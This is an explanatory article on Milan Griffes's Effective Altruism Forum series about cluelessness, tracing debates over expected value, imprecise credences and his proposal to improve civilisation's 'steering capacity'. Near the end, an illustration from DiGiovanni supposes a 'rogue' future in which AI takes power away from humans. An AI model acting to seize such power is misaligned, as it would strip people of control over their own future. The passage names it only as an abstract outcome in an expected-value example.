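# Milan Griffes on cluelessness, longtermism and effective altruism's focus on AI risk

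## Who is Milan Griffes, and why does he think altruists are clueless?

Milan Griffes is a former research analyst at GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones to donors. He writes mainly on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he has argued since 2017 that people who set out to do good often cannot tell whether their actions do good overall.

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others. Its members devote money and careers to causes such as global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. Many accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because most of the people who will ever live may live then. Longtermists are especially concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

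Effective altruists compare options with uncertain results by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gift with a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives, more than a gift certain to save three. The same calculation makes existential-risk work attractive. If the future could hold a trillion people, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth a million lives in expectation. The method requires estimates of the values and probabilities, and Griffes doubts that anyone can make them for most of an action's effects.

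### From charity evaluation to the Forum

Griffes wrote two posts for GiveWell's blog, both about how hard it is to work out what a donation achieves. In one he reported errors in GiveWell's analysis of the charity Development Media International. Correcting them raised the charity's estimated cost per life saved by 39%, from $5,236 to $7,264.

The other post, *History of Philanthropy Case Study* (2015), is Griffes's introduction to a case study by Benjamin Soskis on the Affordable Care Act, the American health care law of 2010. Soskis concluded that philanthropic money as a whole had played a critical part in the law's passage, but he could not separate one funder's contribution from another's. Many people thought the breadth and variety of the funding were essential to the result, but they also made any single grant hard to evaluate. Soskis was studying one law five years after Congress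 passed it, whereas Griffes's later posts concern effects that nobody has yet seen.

Griffes left GiveWell to explore neglected causes, including psychedelics for mental health. In 2019 he offered Forum readers $700 in prizes for the best arguments against making psychedelics an EA cause. According to The Org's *Milan Griffes*, a third-party career profile, he was also head of risk at the remittance company Sendwave, co-founded Atman Retreat and became a principal at Lionheart Ventures in June 2022. In *Lionheart Ventures*, St Anne's College, Oxford, describes the firm as a Silicon Valley venture capital company that invests mainly in AI and "frontier mental health technologies".

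On the Forum, Griffes lists his interests as human awakening, "sentient flourishing" and the alignment of powerful AI systems. His posts there continue to April 2025 and cover topics including meditation, AI safety and the movement's finances. In 2022, another member reposted his list of the movement's blindspots. Readers' votes on his posts since 2020 range from −57 to 79.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

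Griffes took the word "cluelessness" from academic philosophy. It means having no good grounds for saying whether an action's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative. His main source is the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, whose *Cluelessness* (2016) separates a harmless form of the problem from a troubling one.

Greaves begins with someone who pauses on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of the rest of both their journeys, so they delay or hurry other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a difference of a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child grows up, does different things and affects which other children are born. The consequences continue through later generations, and many of them matter far more than helping one person across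 the road.

The example of the children shows that remote effects need not fade like ripples on a pond, as earlier philosophers had hoped they would. Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that the good and bad effects are also unlikely to roughly cancel. If you take one step forward or back on each toss of a coin, your average distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of tosses, and after 10,000 tosses it is about 80 steps. A long series of independent good and bad effects will likewise almost never sum to something near zero. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

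That sounds ruinous, but people choose by expected value, and there the unknown effects can drop out. Suppose the world will contain either outcome E1 or outcome E2. Let *p* be the probability that helping the old lady leads to E1 and walking on leads to E2, and let *q* be the probability of the reverse. The contribution to the difference in expected value between helping and walking on is then

(*p* − *q*) × (value of E1 − value of E2).

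Helping her might, through some chain of accidents, produce an extra murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking on. Greaves says that each such story has a "precise counterpart" that is exactly as plausible. So *p* equals *q*, the product is zero, and only the foreseeable effects remain. This is simple cluelessness, which Greaves thinks should trouble nobody.

The step from "no reason to favour either" to "equal probabilities" relies on the principle of indifference. James Lenman, who had pressed the cluelessness objection against consequentialism in 2000, rejected that principle. The general form of the principle does lead to contradictions. If all you know is that someone is about to take a single-coloured book off a shelf, indifference between "red" and "not red" gives red a probability of one half, while indifference among ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves grants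 this but replies that some restricted version must be true, since ordinary reasoning about coins and medical trials depends on one, and that the precise-counterpart cases clearly fall within it.

Complex cluelessness arises where no such mirror image exists. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseen consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of the alternative, and other reasons to think the opposite, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. The standard estimate of its cost-effectiveness counts the deaths of young children that the nets avert. Saving those children also changes the size of the population, both directly and through later births, and the total effect on other people may well exceed the benefit to the children. There are serious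 arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. The arguments for overpopulation do not mirror those for underpopulation, and no plausible principle requires assigning each side a probability of one half when the arguments are inconclusive.

Greaves is tentative about what follows from cluelessness. She explores modelling it with imprecise credences, which use a set of probability functions instead of a single one. She also notes that choosing a degree course or deciding whether to give up caffeine has the same structure, yet few people feel paralysed by these decisions. She suggests that donors who do feel paralysed may be exaggerating the problem.

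### What Griffes claims in *What consequences?*

Griffes raised the problem on the Forum in a four-part series, collected there as *Consequentialist Cluelessness*. The first post, *What consequences?*, appeared on 23 November 2017. He wrote that he expected cluelessness to be "a profound challenge" to EA as it was then, and that he was publishing in instalments so that readers could change his mind.

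He sorts an action's effects into three classes:

| Class | What it covers | How far anyone can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate | Early effects on the people or animals the action is meant for | Relatively easy to observe |
| Indirect | Early effects on others | Relatively difficult to observe |
| Long-run | Effects on anyone that come much later | Impossible to observe; open only to estimates |

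EA writers had often lumped the last two together as "flow-through effects". Griffes wanted to distinguish effects that happen soon to bystanders from effects that happen much later.

Griffes says effective altruists deal with this spread of consequences in one of two ways. People who follow the "brute-good" approach pick a unit that captures near effects, convert other benefits into it and rank projects by the total. GiveWell, for instance, uses deaths averted and their equivalents. Griffes sees the same approach in animal welfare, global development and EA movement-building. People who follow the existential-risk approach look almost entirely at whether humanity survives into the far future, and count nearer effects only where they bear on that. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who reduced the utilitarian's task to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Griffes says both groups mention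 effects between the near term and the far future only in passing, if at all, although these effects probably make up a substantial part of what most projects do.

A brute-good ranking is sound only if the uncounted effects are negligible, cancel out, or point the same way as the counted ones. Greaves had already argued against the first possibility and, in complex cases, against the second. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing from within EA in 2014, defended the third. He held that helping people now tends to have good long-term effects as well, so near benefits can serve as a reasonable proxy. Griffes, who quotes him in a footnote, responds with examples rather than a general argument that the proxy fails.

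The bednet example is the most developed of these. In 2017 AMF funded its largest distribution up to that time, more than 12 million nets in Uganda, a country with a history of armed rebel groups. The project looks excellent if judged by malaria cases alone. Griffes then lists other possible effects. More surviving children might mean more child soldiers for rebel groups to recruit. Millions of foreign-made nets might disrupt local suppliers and breed resentment of foreign aid. Lower child mortality during a fundamentalist Christian revival might help entrench that value system, with bad results later.

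He claims only that each of these effects is possible, with "a non-negligible, unknown probability", and says explicitly that he is not calling any of them likely. Because there are many such effects, he argues, we are clueless in advance about the overall result. He makes the same limited claim about a 2013 protest by animal activists at a Chipotle restaurant in San Francisco, which may have raised awareness among the diners but may also have made the movement look dangerous or split it.

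Even in that limited form, the argument has a weakness. Calling a probability non-negligible means roughly estimating it, and Griffes gives no basis for his estimate. His three Ugandan stories also all end in harm, but a reader could just as easily write three in which healthier children make the country calmer and richer. A list of possible harms does not show that the sign of the total effect is in doubt. Greaves's version of the bednet case is stronger, because saving lives systematically changes the population and there are real arguments on both sides about whether that change is good.

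Griffes thinks that cluelessness is less of a problem for existential-risk work, because projects can at least be judged by how much they reduce the risk. But it is hard to estimate that reduction credibly. His example is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying sulphates that reflect sunlight. It would cost only tens of billions of dollars, so a small country badly hurt by climate change might do it without consulting anyone, and in the extreme case the cooling might make the Earth's surface uninhabitable. Someone worried about this could campaign in public, but it is unclear whether that would help. Publicity might lower the risk by leading to international agreements on the technology, or raise it by bringing the idea to governments that had never considered it. Keeping quiet is also risky, because secret research can leak, and a leak might do more damage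 than open publication.

This example fits Greaves's conditions much better than the Ugandan one does, because it has two definite mechanisms working in opposite directions and no agreed way to weigh them. Griffes concludes only that we are clueless "to some extent", and that a closer study of how states would behave could make the estimates more believable.

### Baby Hitler and the test of symmetry

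Griffes's most criticized example was an Austrian doctor called to treat the infant Adolf Hitler. Judging only by the immediate effects, the doctor should obviously save the child. Griffes says the choice is no longer straightforward once later history is considered, because the child's death might have prevented Nazism, or Nazism might have arisen without him. He anticipated the objection that no doctor could have known what would follow, and replied that this ignorance is his point.

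One commenter said that the example undermined the argument. A doctor with no reason to think the baby more likely to become a dictator than a great scientist can treat the two possibilities as cancelling out, which makes this a case of simple cluelessness. The post *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* generalises the reply, arguing that effects we know nothing about don't change an action's expected value, so saving a child still has an expected value of one life saved.

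Griffes answered that he was "fuzzy" on the distinction, and noted that Greaves herself admits her talk of systematic tendencies is imprecise. He suggested that cluelessness might be simple when every consequence we imagine has an opposite that "feels about as likely". But he found that test "unsatisfyingly subjective", because it depends on what seems equally likely to a person and on whether they think of the opposite at all.

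Another commenter offered a stricter test, in which the same consequence *C* must be as probable if you act as if you refrain (P(*C* | act) = P(*C* | no act)). This test removes much of the subjectivity and is closer to what Greaves wrote. Under it, the scientist reply was too quick, because a dictator and a scientist are different outcomes, and weighing them requires judging how probable and how important each is. The doctor is also deciding whether to save a child's life, which has the same effects on population that Greaves treats as complex in the bednet case.

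The critic was still right about the story Griffes chose to tell, which is vivid because of hindsight that no doctor had. Griffes also said in the same thread that he was convinced by Greaves's arguments against Lenman, which are that nobody should worry about far-fetched dictators. To support his conclusion, he needs cases with identifiable reasons on both sides. How many there are depends on where one draws the line between these cases and the far-fetched ones. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a later philosophical discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

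Another commenter thought the doctor's calculation was easy, since killing a random baby in case he becomes a dictator harms society in expectation. Griffes intuitively agreed with that conclusion but doubted that anyone could do the calculation, which would require believable estimates of the long-run harm from a totalitarian regime and from a social norm of infanticide.

### Do most actions matter to the far future?

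A reader who cited the economist Robin Hanson raised a different kind of objection. The reader suggested that influence on the far future probably follows a power law, so that a few actions have enormous effects and most have very little. If so, a donor could usually ignore the long run. But the reader admitted that in a large enough universe, even a relatively small influence may be large in absolute terms.

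Griffes agreed about the distribution but said that it is very hard to tell beforehand which actions will be important. The reader disagreed and suggested looking for pivotal events in history that resemble the action in question, then estimating how many people took similar actions without much effect. That would give a base rate, but it would depend on choosing the right comparisons. Greaves's argument about conceptions also limits the objection. Because almost any act changes who will exist, "little effect" has to mean that the act does not push the future in any direction we could expect, rather than that it makes little actual difference to history. Whether this is true of bednets or aerosol campaigns is the point in dispute.

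Other readers questioned how he had described the movement. One pointed out that some effective altruists aim to prevent futures containing vast suffering, rather than to ensure survival. Griffes said he had been counting such risks as a kind of existential risk. Another reader pointed out that a full long-run evaluation would cover many features of a civilisation's quality and safety. A third asked whether existing models that combine several kinds of impact already addressed his concern. Griffes later replied that he was sceptical of quantitative models of the far future given what we now know, though he had not studied those models.

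Griffes ends the post by considering whether altruists could become less clueless over time by investigating, adding what they find to their estimates and changing course when plans go wrong. This would make the problem less serious, but he thought that "despite best efforts we will remain clueless to an important extent".

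## Can expected value or more research solve the problem?

One reply to cluelessness is that it is ordinary uncertainty about facts, which effective altruists already have a method for handling. A donor who cannot foresee the long-run effects of bednets should, on this view, make best guesses and choose the option with the highest expected value. Griffes took up this reply on 21 December 2017 in the second post of his series, *"Just take the expected value"*.

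Griffes accepts this in the abstract but distrusts the numbers. Anyone can list the possible results of rolling a die and say how likely each one is, but nobody can list everything that might follow from handing out 12 million nets. Bayesian statistics treats probabilities as degrees of belief and updates them on evidence. Griffes notes that Leonard Savage, who worked out much of the theory behind it, thought its decision theory applied only to "small world" problems. People can still come up with a number for the nets, but Griffes doubts any number that doesn't come from a clear model of the world. He expects that people asked how they got such an estimate would say something like "it seems about right".

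Griffes also objects to how people merge estimates. Someone may find several probabilities sensible and then settle on a single best guess without being able to explain how they reached it. He thinks this would be a problem even if each of the original estimates came from a good model.

### When one credence becomes several

Griffes draws on Greaves's discussion of imprecise credences. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Greaves explores the idea that when the evidence does not favour one probability function over certain others, a rational person must keep all of them, in a set called the representor. Griffes paraphrases this as a description of how people actually think. One commenter replied that they held no such set, and that anyone who did was presumably making a mistake. That is a fair reply to the paraphrase, but it doesn't address Greaves's idea, which is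 about what rationality requires.

An invented example shows why the set matters. Suppose a programme does 100 units of good now. Its long-run effect is worth +10,000 units with probability *p* and −10,000 otherwise, and the alternative is to do nothing, which counts as zero. The programme's expected value is

100 + 10,000 × (2*p* − 1).

At *p* = 0.49 this comes to −100, and at *p* = 0.52 it comes to +500. The break-even point is 0.495, so someone whose representor covers 0.49 to 0.52 can't say whether the programme is better than nothing. Such a small range prevents an answer because the long-run stakes are a hundred times the immediate benefit. With long-run stakes of 1,000 units, the same range would give between +80 and +140, and the programme would be worth running at every credence in that range.

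The philosopher Andreas Mogensen applied this kind of reasoning to charity in a draft paper, which Pablo (2019) shared with the Forum in *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*. He uses the maximality rule, under which a person prefers one option to another only if every function in the representor ranks the first higher. He argues that our evidence about indirect effects is so ambiguous that the rule may not even favour AMF over the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

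### Where should a credence come from?

A commenter told Griffes that he was "partway through reinventing Bayesian model uncertainty". Griffes asked for an example from practical ethics, which the commenter did not feel qualified to give. The Bayesian approach is to assign probabilities to the possible values of *p* and take the weighted average. If every value between 0.49 and 0.52 is equally likely, the average is 0.505, the expected value is +200 and the programme should go ahead. But the result depends on the weights. Someone who leaned towards the low end and averaged 0.494 would get −20 and turn the programme down. Averaging always produces an answer, but the weights need the same justification that *p* did.

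Another critic agreed that many long-run estimates are poor but blamed the modelling. Estimates based on thin evidence suffer from the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best is often one that somebody has overestimated. The critic thought people should correct their estimates for this, and could do so while still using expected value. The critic described two investors who both think Pepsi's shares have a 50% chance of beating the market. One knows nothing about the company, and the other has studied it for a week and found that the good and bad news balance. A tip from an insider might move the first investor to 55% but the second to 51% at most. So a Bayesian can already distinguish a well-founded belief from a shaky one by how far new information would shift it.

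Jesse Clifton, whom Griffes had thanked for feedback on a draft, pointed out that for a strict Bayesian, an expected value is whatever follows from a person's own probabilities and values. There is therefore no true expected value for an estimate to miss. But Clifton thought those probabilities should come from models of the world with a record of successful prediction. He thought it reasonable to ask "P is my credence, but should I trust it?" because people already care about this when they score their forecasts. Griffes agreed, and added that accuracy is very hard to assess when many of the causes are unknown and the effects take a long time to appear.

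This standard explains why a guess about Uganda in 2100 deserves less trust than a guess about next year's election, but not what to do with the guess about Uganda. No model has a record of predicting a charity's effects a century ahead, so the standard counts against every long-run credence, including the credence that good and bad effects balance. The donor still has to do something with the money. When the critic said that abandoning subjective probabilities would not make the distant future any easier to observe, Griffes conceded the point and said he had no "fully articulated view". Imprecise credences don't solve the problem either, because the endpoints of a range such as 0.49 to 0.52 need a justification if 0.505 does.

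### Crucial considerations and the precautionary principle

If poor models are the problem, more research might solve it. Griffes had guessed in *What consequences?* that cluelessness was "quite intractable", and he argued for this in his third post, *How tractable is cluelessness?*, on 29 December 2017. He borrowed Nick Bostrom's idea of a crucial consideration, a fact or argument that would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort. Griffes says that people know enough to act once they have found every crucial consideration that bears on the decision. They don't need to find every ordinary consideration, because those would only lead to small corrections, but missing a crucial one could be disastrous.

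Griffes thinks careful investigation might well uncover all the crucial considerations among an action's indirect consequences, which happen soon. He is much less hopeful about long-run consequences, because forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. In his judgement, no one is likely to make believable predictions of effects more than 30 years away "anytime soon". Most decisions have effects beyond that point, so an unknown crucial consideration could always lie there. Because the future is so vast, he says, even a small probability of one "should give us pause".

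Griffes concludes that altruists should follow an "ethical precautionary principle", which means always acting as if there were an unknown crucial consideration that would strongly affect their decision if they knew about it. He denies that this leads to paralysis, because putting every resource into analysis is also a decision. He thinks the principle favours some areas of work over others, but leaves the details to the fourth post.

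A commenter tested the principle on frying an egg. They thought this was unlikely to have large long-term effects, so even a very cautious person could do it. They saw founding a company that grows very large, or radically changing government policy, as different. They wondered whether altruists should accept something close to paralysis about big decisions, and even aim for a world that makes fewer of them. But they admitted that frying the egg might matter as much as the doctor's visit to the infant Hitler.

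Greaves's argument about conceptions suggests that even an everyday act might have large unseen effects, but this is simple cluelessness and gives no reason to hesitate. Large unseen effects therefore don't call for caution unless some undiscovered reason favours one option. Under Griffes's principle, people assume that such a reason exists without knowing which option it favours, so the principle applies equally to funding a project and to refusing it. A familiar precautionary rule, such as testing a drug before selling it, at least identifies the risky option.

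Griffes also treats a small probability of having missed something as a certainty. An expected-value calculation would weight that probability by what the discovery might change. Nobody can confirm that they have found the last crucial consideration, so researchers who follow the principle have no point at which to stop.

### Lewis on fragile credences

Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, starts from the same worry but reaches a more usable conclusion. He thinks people should make precise best guesses and then ask how much further thought would change them. In simple cluelessness, as Lewis explains it, credences are resilient. Nobody will ever work out which small delay to a stranger's journey leads to better descendants, so studying the question is a waste of time. Complex cluelessness, for Lewis, is marked by fragile credences, such as his own about whether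 economic growth in poorer countries is good for the long-run future. That question is also very hard to answer, but he expects that an hour, a week or a decade of thought would move his estimate.

In the invented programme, the best guess of *p* = 0.505 gives an expected value of +200. Suppose a study would move the guess to either 0.49 or 0.52, with equal chances. The donor would drop the programme at 0.49 and get zero, or keep it at 0.52 and expect +500. The average is +250, which is 50 more than without the study, so the study is worth 50 units. If it would instead move the guess to either 0.40 or 0.61, the average is +1,150 and the study is worth 950. A study that could not change the guess would be worth nothing. This calculation gives researchers a way to decide when to stop, which Griffes's principle lacks.

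Lewis believes that effective altruists have probably put too much effort into easier questions, such as how many deaths distributing bed nets prevents, and too little into harder ones, such as the effects of growth. If researchers kept finding new considerations without end, each reversing the last, he would treat the matter like simple cluelessness and be roughly indifferent to it. Under Griffes's principle, they would keep acting as though the next reversal mattered.

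One reader doubted that such research would ever affect a decision about AMF. If long-run effects dominate and people can learn to predict them, the reader argued, donors should look for the project with the best long-run effects. It would be a suspicious coincidence if that were a charity they had chosen for saving children from malaria. The objection seems right about bednets, but it supports Lewis's broader view that long-run questions deserve more study.

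Lewis also argues against imprecise credences. Under the maximality rule, a single credence function that disagrees with the rest is enough to prevent a comparison. In the invented example, five-sixths of the range from 0.49 to 0.52 favours the programme, but the rule doesn't rank the options because the remaining sixth does not. He thinks people nearly always have some sense of which values are more plausible and do better to use it. A wide representor may also never narrow. If you start with every possible credence function for a coin of unknown bias, then after any number of tosses, almost any credence in heads could still result from one of those functions.

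Lewis's other evidence comes from forecasting. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019, although he knew almost nothing about the politics involved. No country scheduled one. Across his forecasts, his Brier score, which measures squared error and is better when lower, was about 0.23, while the median forecaster scored about 0.32 on the same questions. Both results are much better than chance. Lewis reports a score of 0.02 for his 10% forecast, so he must be using the version of the score that adds the errors on "yes" and "no", in which answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. A commenter gave the score for answering 50% every time as 0.25, which would mean that the median forecaster did worse than chance, but that figure applies to the version that counts only the error on "yes".

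This is good evidence that quick, precise guesses carry information about events a year or so away. Lewis argues that long-run questions differ only in degree, because both depend on chains of very uncertain inferences. But he acknowledges that none of the questions about long-term consequences has resolved yet. The forecasting record therefore cannot show how quickly accuracy declines as forecasts look further ahead, which is what Griffes's 30-year limit concerns.

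### The dispute since 2025

In *Should you go with your best guess?* (27 January 2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues at length against precise credences, drawing on earlier writing with Clifton. He thinks people should sometimes suspend judgement about which of two outcomes is more likely, and that the number you would give if forced to choose need not be what you believe. He also argues that success in geopolitical forecasting doesn't settle the matter, because our beliefs about how far that skill carries over to the distant future should themselves be indeterminate.

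DiGiovanni later built a wider argument on what he calls unawareness, the fact that many possible consequences of our actions have never occurred to us. He says that to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that its consequences would be better overall. Our picture of those consequences is too coarse to provide one, and any precise total would be arbitrary. He concludes that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other, though reasons such as honesty and compassion still apply.

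Slightly better evidence doesn't change this. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who has no idea whether pausing AI development would raise or lower existential risk. He thinks that person should still have no idea if an open letter calling for a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000. Similarly, raising the invented programme's immediate benefit from 100 to 150 shifts its range of expected values to between −50 and +550, which still includes zero.

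*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a 2026 reply, calls it "wildly premature" to treat full cluelessness as settled and close off further inquiry. The warning is reasonable, but DiGiovanni's claim is about what people have reason to prefer now, and he has invited others to refute it. In August 2026, a Forum competition for critiques of his argument drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*).

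One entrant asked why the argument doesn't apply to eating a sandwich. DiGiovanni had answered that people understand how sandwiches work and have a long record of eating them safely. The entrant replied that nobody's understanding of sandwiches can include unknown dangers, and that past sandwiches are evidence only if this one resembles them. The entrant argued that if people can still make a best guess about lunch, they can make a less reliable one about the far future. DiGiovanni accepts that beliefs about everyday matters are imprecise too, but says the imprecision is too small to affect the choice. The two versions of the invented programme support him, since the same range of credences settles the choice when the long-run stakes are 1,000 units but not when they are 10,000.

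Elliott Thornley won first prize with an argument that works even if credences are imprecise. Suppose two probability functions represent a person's credences. Option A has an expected value of +10 on the first and −10 on the second, option B has the reverse, and option C has −1 on both. Neither A nor B beats C on both functions. But tossing a coin between A and B has an expected value of zero on both, so the person has grounds to prefer the coin toss to C. Thornley's argument would let altruists rule out options like C, which are not best on any function. The judge who reviewed the essay admired it but thought being best on one function was weak support for an action that might look terrible on another.

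Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed comparing the midpoints of each option's range of expected values. The midpoint for the original programme is +200, the same as the Bayesian average. One judge objected that the edges of a real person's representor are too vague for the method to give guidance. The judges were Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, who had all helped develop the case for imprecise credences. They withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000 and said the essays had not significantly changed their minds.

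Another reader questioned whether cluelessness affects what people should do. If it is true, it gives no reason to prefer a different action, so people may as well do what they had planned. DiGiovanni replied that they should at least be honest about why they are doing it. Someone who works on a cause only because nobody has suggested anything better will be more willing to switch when somebody does.

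## How does he say we should act while clueless?

In *Doing good while clueless*, the last post of his series, published on 15 February 2018, Griffes proposed working on whatever will help future people deal with problems that nobody can foresee today. He called his thinking preliminary and expected it to contain errors.

He says the argument only makes sense to readers who already believe that the far future matters a lot, and he cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's case for that belief. So the post argues that longtermists should change their priorities, not that they should abandon longtermism.

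### Steering without a full map

Griffes compares civilisation to a spacecraft whose occupants are looking for a star system to settle. The promising systems are all far away, and the voyagers have no complete map of the route to any of them. They can still guess at a destination, plot a course and adjust it as they go. He calls what they need for this "steering capacity" and divides it into five attributes:

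- **Intent:** a clear idea of what they are looking for.
- **Coordination:** the ability to agree on where to go.
- **Wisdom:** the judgement to recognise a promising system, or a threat, when they meet one.
- **Capability:** a craft powerful enough to reach the place they choose.
- **Predictive power:** the ability to see far enough ahead to avoid obstacles.

Because so many long-run consequences are unknown, problems will arise that nobody planned for. The people alive then will have to handle them, and should see them more clearly than we can now. He concludes that projects whose main known effect is to improve steering capacity matter more than projects valued mainly for their proximate consequences, such as preventing malaria with bednets.

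### What he would fund

Griffes recommends five kinds of work. He connects the first three fairly directly to particular attributes, but the last two are harder to match to an attribute. When a reader complained that he had not tied his priorities back to the attributes, Griffes called the criticism "a good point".

| Priority | Attribute it mainly serves | Examples he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding what matters | Intent | Research on consciousness and on comparing human and animal lives |
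| Improving governance | Coordination | Better existing institutions; experiments such as self-governing settlements at sea |
| Improving foresight | Predictive power | Philip Tetlock's forecasting project, prediction markets, poll averages |
| Reducing existential risk | None in particular; it keeps the ship intact | AI safety research and projects on other risks |
| Increasing the number of well-intentioned, highly capable people | Several, especially intent and capability | Programmes that teach reasoning skills; possibly psychedelics |

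Griffes describes reducing existential risk as "avoiding large obstacles that lie ahead". By obstacles he means both extinction and "lock-in", where civilisation gets permanently stuck in a poor state. For AI, he points readers to an annual review of safety work by the Forum writer Larks. He thought understanding what matters and improving foresight were probably the two highest priorities, but he held this view "very weakly".

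In *What consequences?*, Griffes expected that effective altruists would need to "radically revise" their beliefs about doing good. The revision he later proposed was milder for longtermists, because effective altruists were already working on all five of his priorities. He had limited himself to areas where this was true and left others, such as education, for another time.

Supporters of global health and animal welfare would have to change more. Griffes lists both under the heading "to deprioritize, maybe". Saving lives or reducing suffering cheaply today is not enough to make a project competitive, so its supporters must show that it improves steering. Global health projects might do this by making societies more stable, which could reduce existential risk. Animals cannot help "steer the ship", he notes, but campaigns for them might widen the range of beings that people care about, which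 would improve civilisation's intent.

During a 2024 Forum debate about global health and animal welfare, Griffes wrote that the positive knock-on effects of extra animal welfare funding were "likely far greater". He gave no reasons in the comment, which is one sentence long. One might have expected him to favour global health, since a child saved from malaria may grow up to help with the steering. His view would fit his framework if changing people's values matters more than adding people, but he is also confidently comparing the kind of effects that he describes in his series as so hard to estimate.

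### A portfolio of reversible projects

Griffes recommends that altruists pursue many different ideas about doing good at once, as long as they can reverse each one, rather than try to find the one best project. He compares this portfolio approach to "hits-based giving" at Open Philanthropy, a large funder with close ties to EA, which backs many promising projects and expects most to fail.

A commenter objected that hits-based giving doesn't imply a portfolio, since it only requires a funder to be roughly neutral about risk. Another weakness of the comparison is that when an ordinary grant fails, the funder usually loses only the money, while a clueless funder worries that the project will do harm.

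Spreading the money across projects does not remove that worry. A portfolio might contain 100 independent projects, each of which does either one unit of good or one unit of harm. If each project has a 55% chance of doing good, the portfolio has about an 82% chance of doing more good than harm. If each has a 45% chance, the portfolio's chance falls to about 13%. Diversifying makes the overall result more predictable only for someone who knows whether the projects tend to do good or harm.

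Reversibility is more useful, because a funder who can stop a project needs to know much less in advance. Suppose a project does either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm every year for ten years. A funder who can't stop it should start only if the chance of good exceeds 50%. A funder who can recognise a harmful project after one year and close it risks 10 units of harm for a possible 100 units of good, so a chance of just over 9% is enough.

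However, stopping a project only helps if the harm shows up in time. Reversibility therefore protects much better against bad indirect effects that appear soon than against the distant ones that make cluelessness so hard to escape. Some of his own priorities are also difficult to undo. If a new training programme turns out to have equipped the wrong people, closing it won't take away their skills.

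Another reader warned against spending too long on preparation, because many direct projects are urgent and acting is sometimes the best way to learn about the world.

### How the attributes fit together

One commenter found the five attributes hard to separate, because wisdom and predictive power both seemed to be about identifying good and bad outcomes. Griffes answered that predictive power means seeing what is coming, while wisdom means judging whether it is good or bad by one's own values. A crew could forecast conditions on a planet perfectly and still be wrong to want to live there. He agreed that the attributes were "all tangled up in each other" and doubted that anyone could usefully draw clean lines between them.

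Another reader wanted to add "sensitivity". If two ships are equally able to make predictions from data, the one with cameras will navigate better. The reader suggested that in EA this would mean basic research into the present state of the world.

Overlapping categories do little damage to the proposal. A harder question from the first commenter was how the attributes combine, and whether it matters which comes first. The commenter compared them with Bostrom's model of technology, insight and coordination, which allows for the possibility that progress in one area should come before progress in another. (A second reader pointed out that Bostrom also treats good values as a separate factor.)

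A simple invented model shows why the order matters. Let the value of the future be intent multiplied by capability, with intent running from −1 for thoroughly bad aims to +1 for thoroughly good ones. Greater capability then improves the future only if intent is positive. Doubling capability from 2 to 4 raises the value from 1 to 2 if intent is +0.5, but lowers it from −1 to −2 if intent is −0.5.

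Griffes barely discusses capability, as the commenter noticed. His fifth priority is capable people who are also well-intentioned, which avoids the worst case in the model, but he doesn't explain how to rank projects that increase only capability. A later reader proposed adding economic growth to the list because it gives humanity more resources. But growth would also give more resources to people with bad aims, and Lewis calls his own credence about its long-run effect fragile.

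The commenter also suggested a better argument for the portfolio. If civilisation needs a minimum level of every attribute, neglecting one could ruin the whole journey, so funders would have good reason to spread their money across all five. Griffes does not say whether he thinks the attributes work this way.

### Can we now compare existential-risk projects?

In his first post, Griffes doubted that anyone could credibly compare existential-risk projects. In the fourth, he recommends such projects as a group, without offering a new way to estimate their effects. A funder who supports a portfolio of projects has less need to rank them exactly, but still needs to know that each one lowers the risk.

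His framework leaves gaps when applied to his earlier example of the aerosol campaign. The reversibility condition counts against publicity, because nobody can take back an idea once governments have heard of it, but it doesn't address the risk of a leak. The framework favours first studying governments more closely, as he had suggested, because that would improve foresight. After that study, the donor may still not know whether to fund the campaign.

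DiGiovanni gives a numerical example in which even a project that mostly works could be harmful. He imagines three long-run outcomes, which he calls benevolent, rogue and malevolent, in descending order of value. In the rogue outcome, AI takes power away from humans. A project moves 10 percentage points of probability from rogue to benevolent, but by accident it also moves one point from rogue to malevolent. If *G* is the gain from replacing rogue with benevolent, and *L* is the loss from replacing rogue with malevolent, the change in expected value is

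0.10 × *G* − 0.01 × *L*.

The project is worthwhile only if *L* is less than ten times *G*. DiGiovanni thinks we picture these futures too vaguely to say whether *L* is that small. His example assumes that we know exactly how the project changes the probabilities, which is more than Griffes thought anyone could estimate.

### Is there a map at all?

In 2018, a commenter thought the steering proposal conflicted with the precautionary principle in Griffes's previous post, because an undiscovered consideration could overturn plans to make people wiser as easily as any other plans. The commenter asked whether we need to be "somewhat clueful already" to become less clueless. Griffes did not reply in the thread.

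Jim Buhler makes a similar objection in *Quick takeaways from Griffes' Doing good while clueless* (2025). The voyagers have an incomplete map, but Buhler asks why we should assume that ours is merely incomplete, since beyond a certain point there may be no map and hardly any chance of making one. In that case we can't assume that the five attributes are good. Well-intentioned people on board might make the journey go worse because of some consideration we have overlooked or never imagined.

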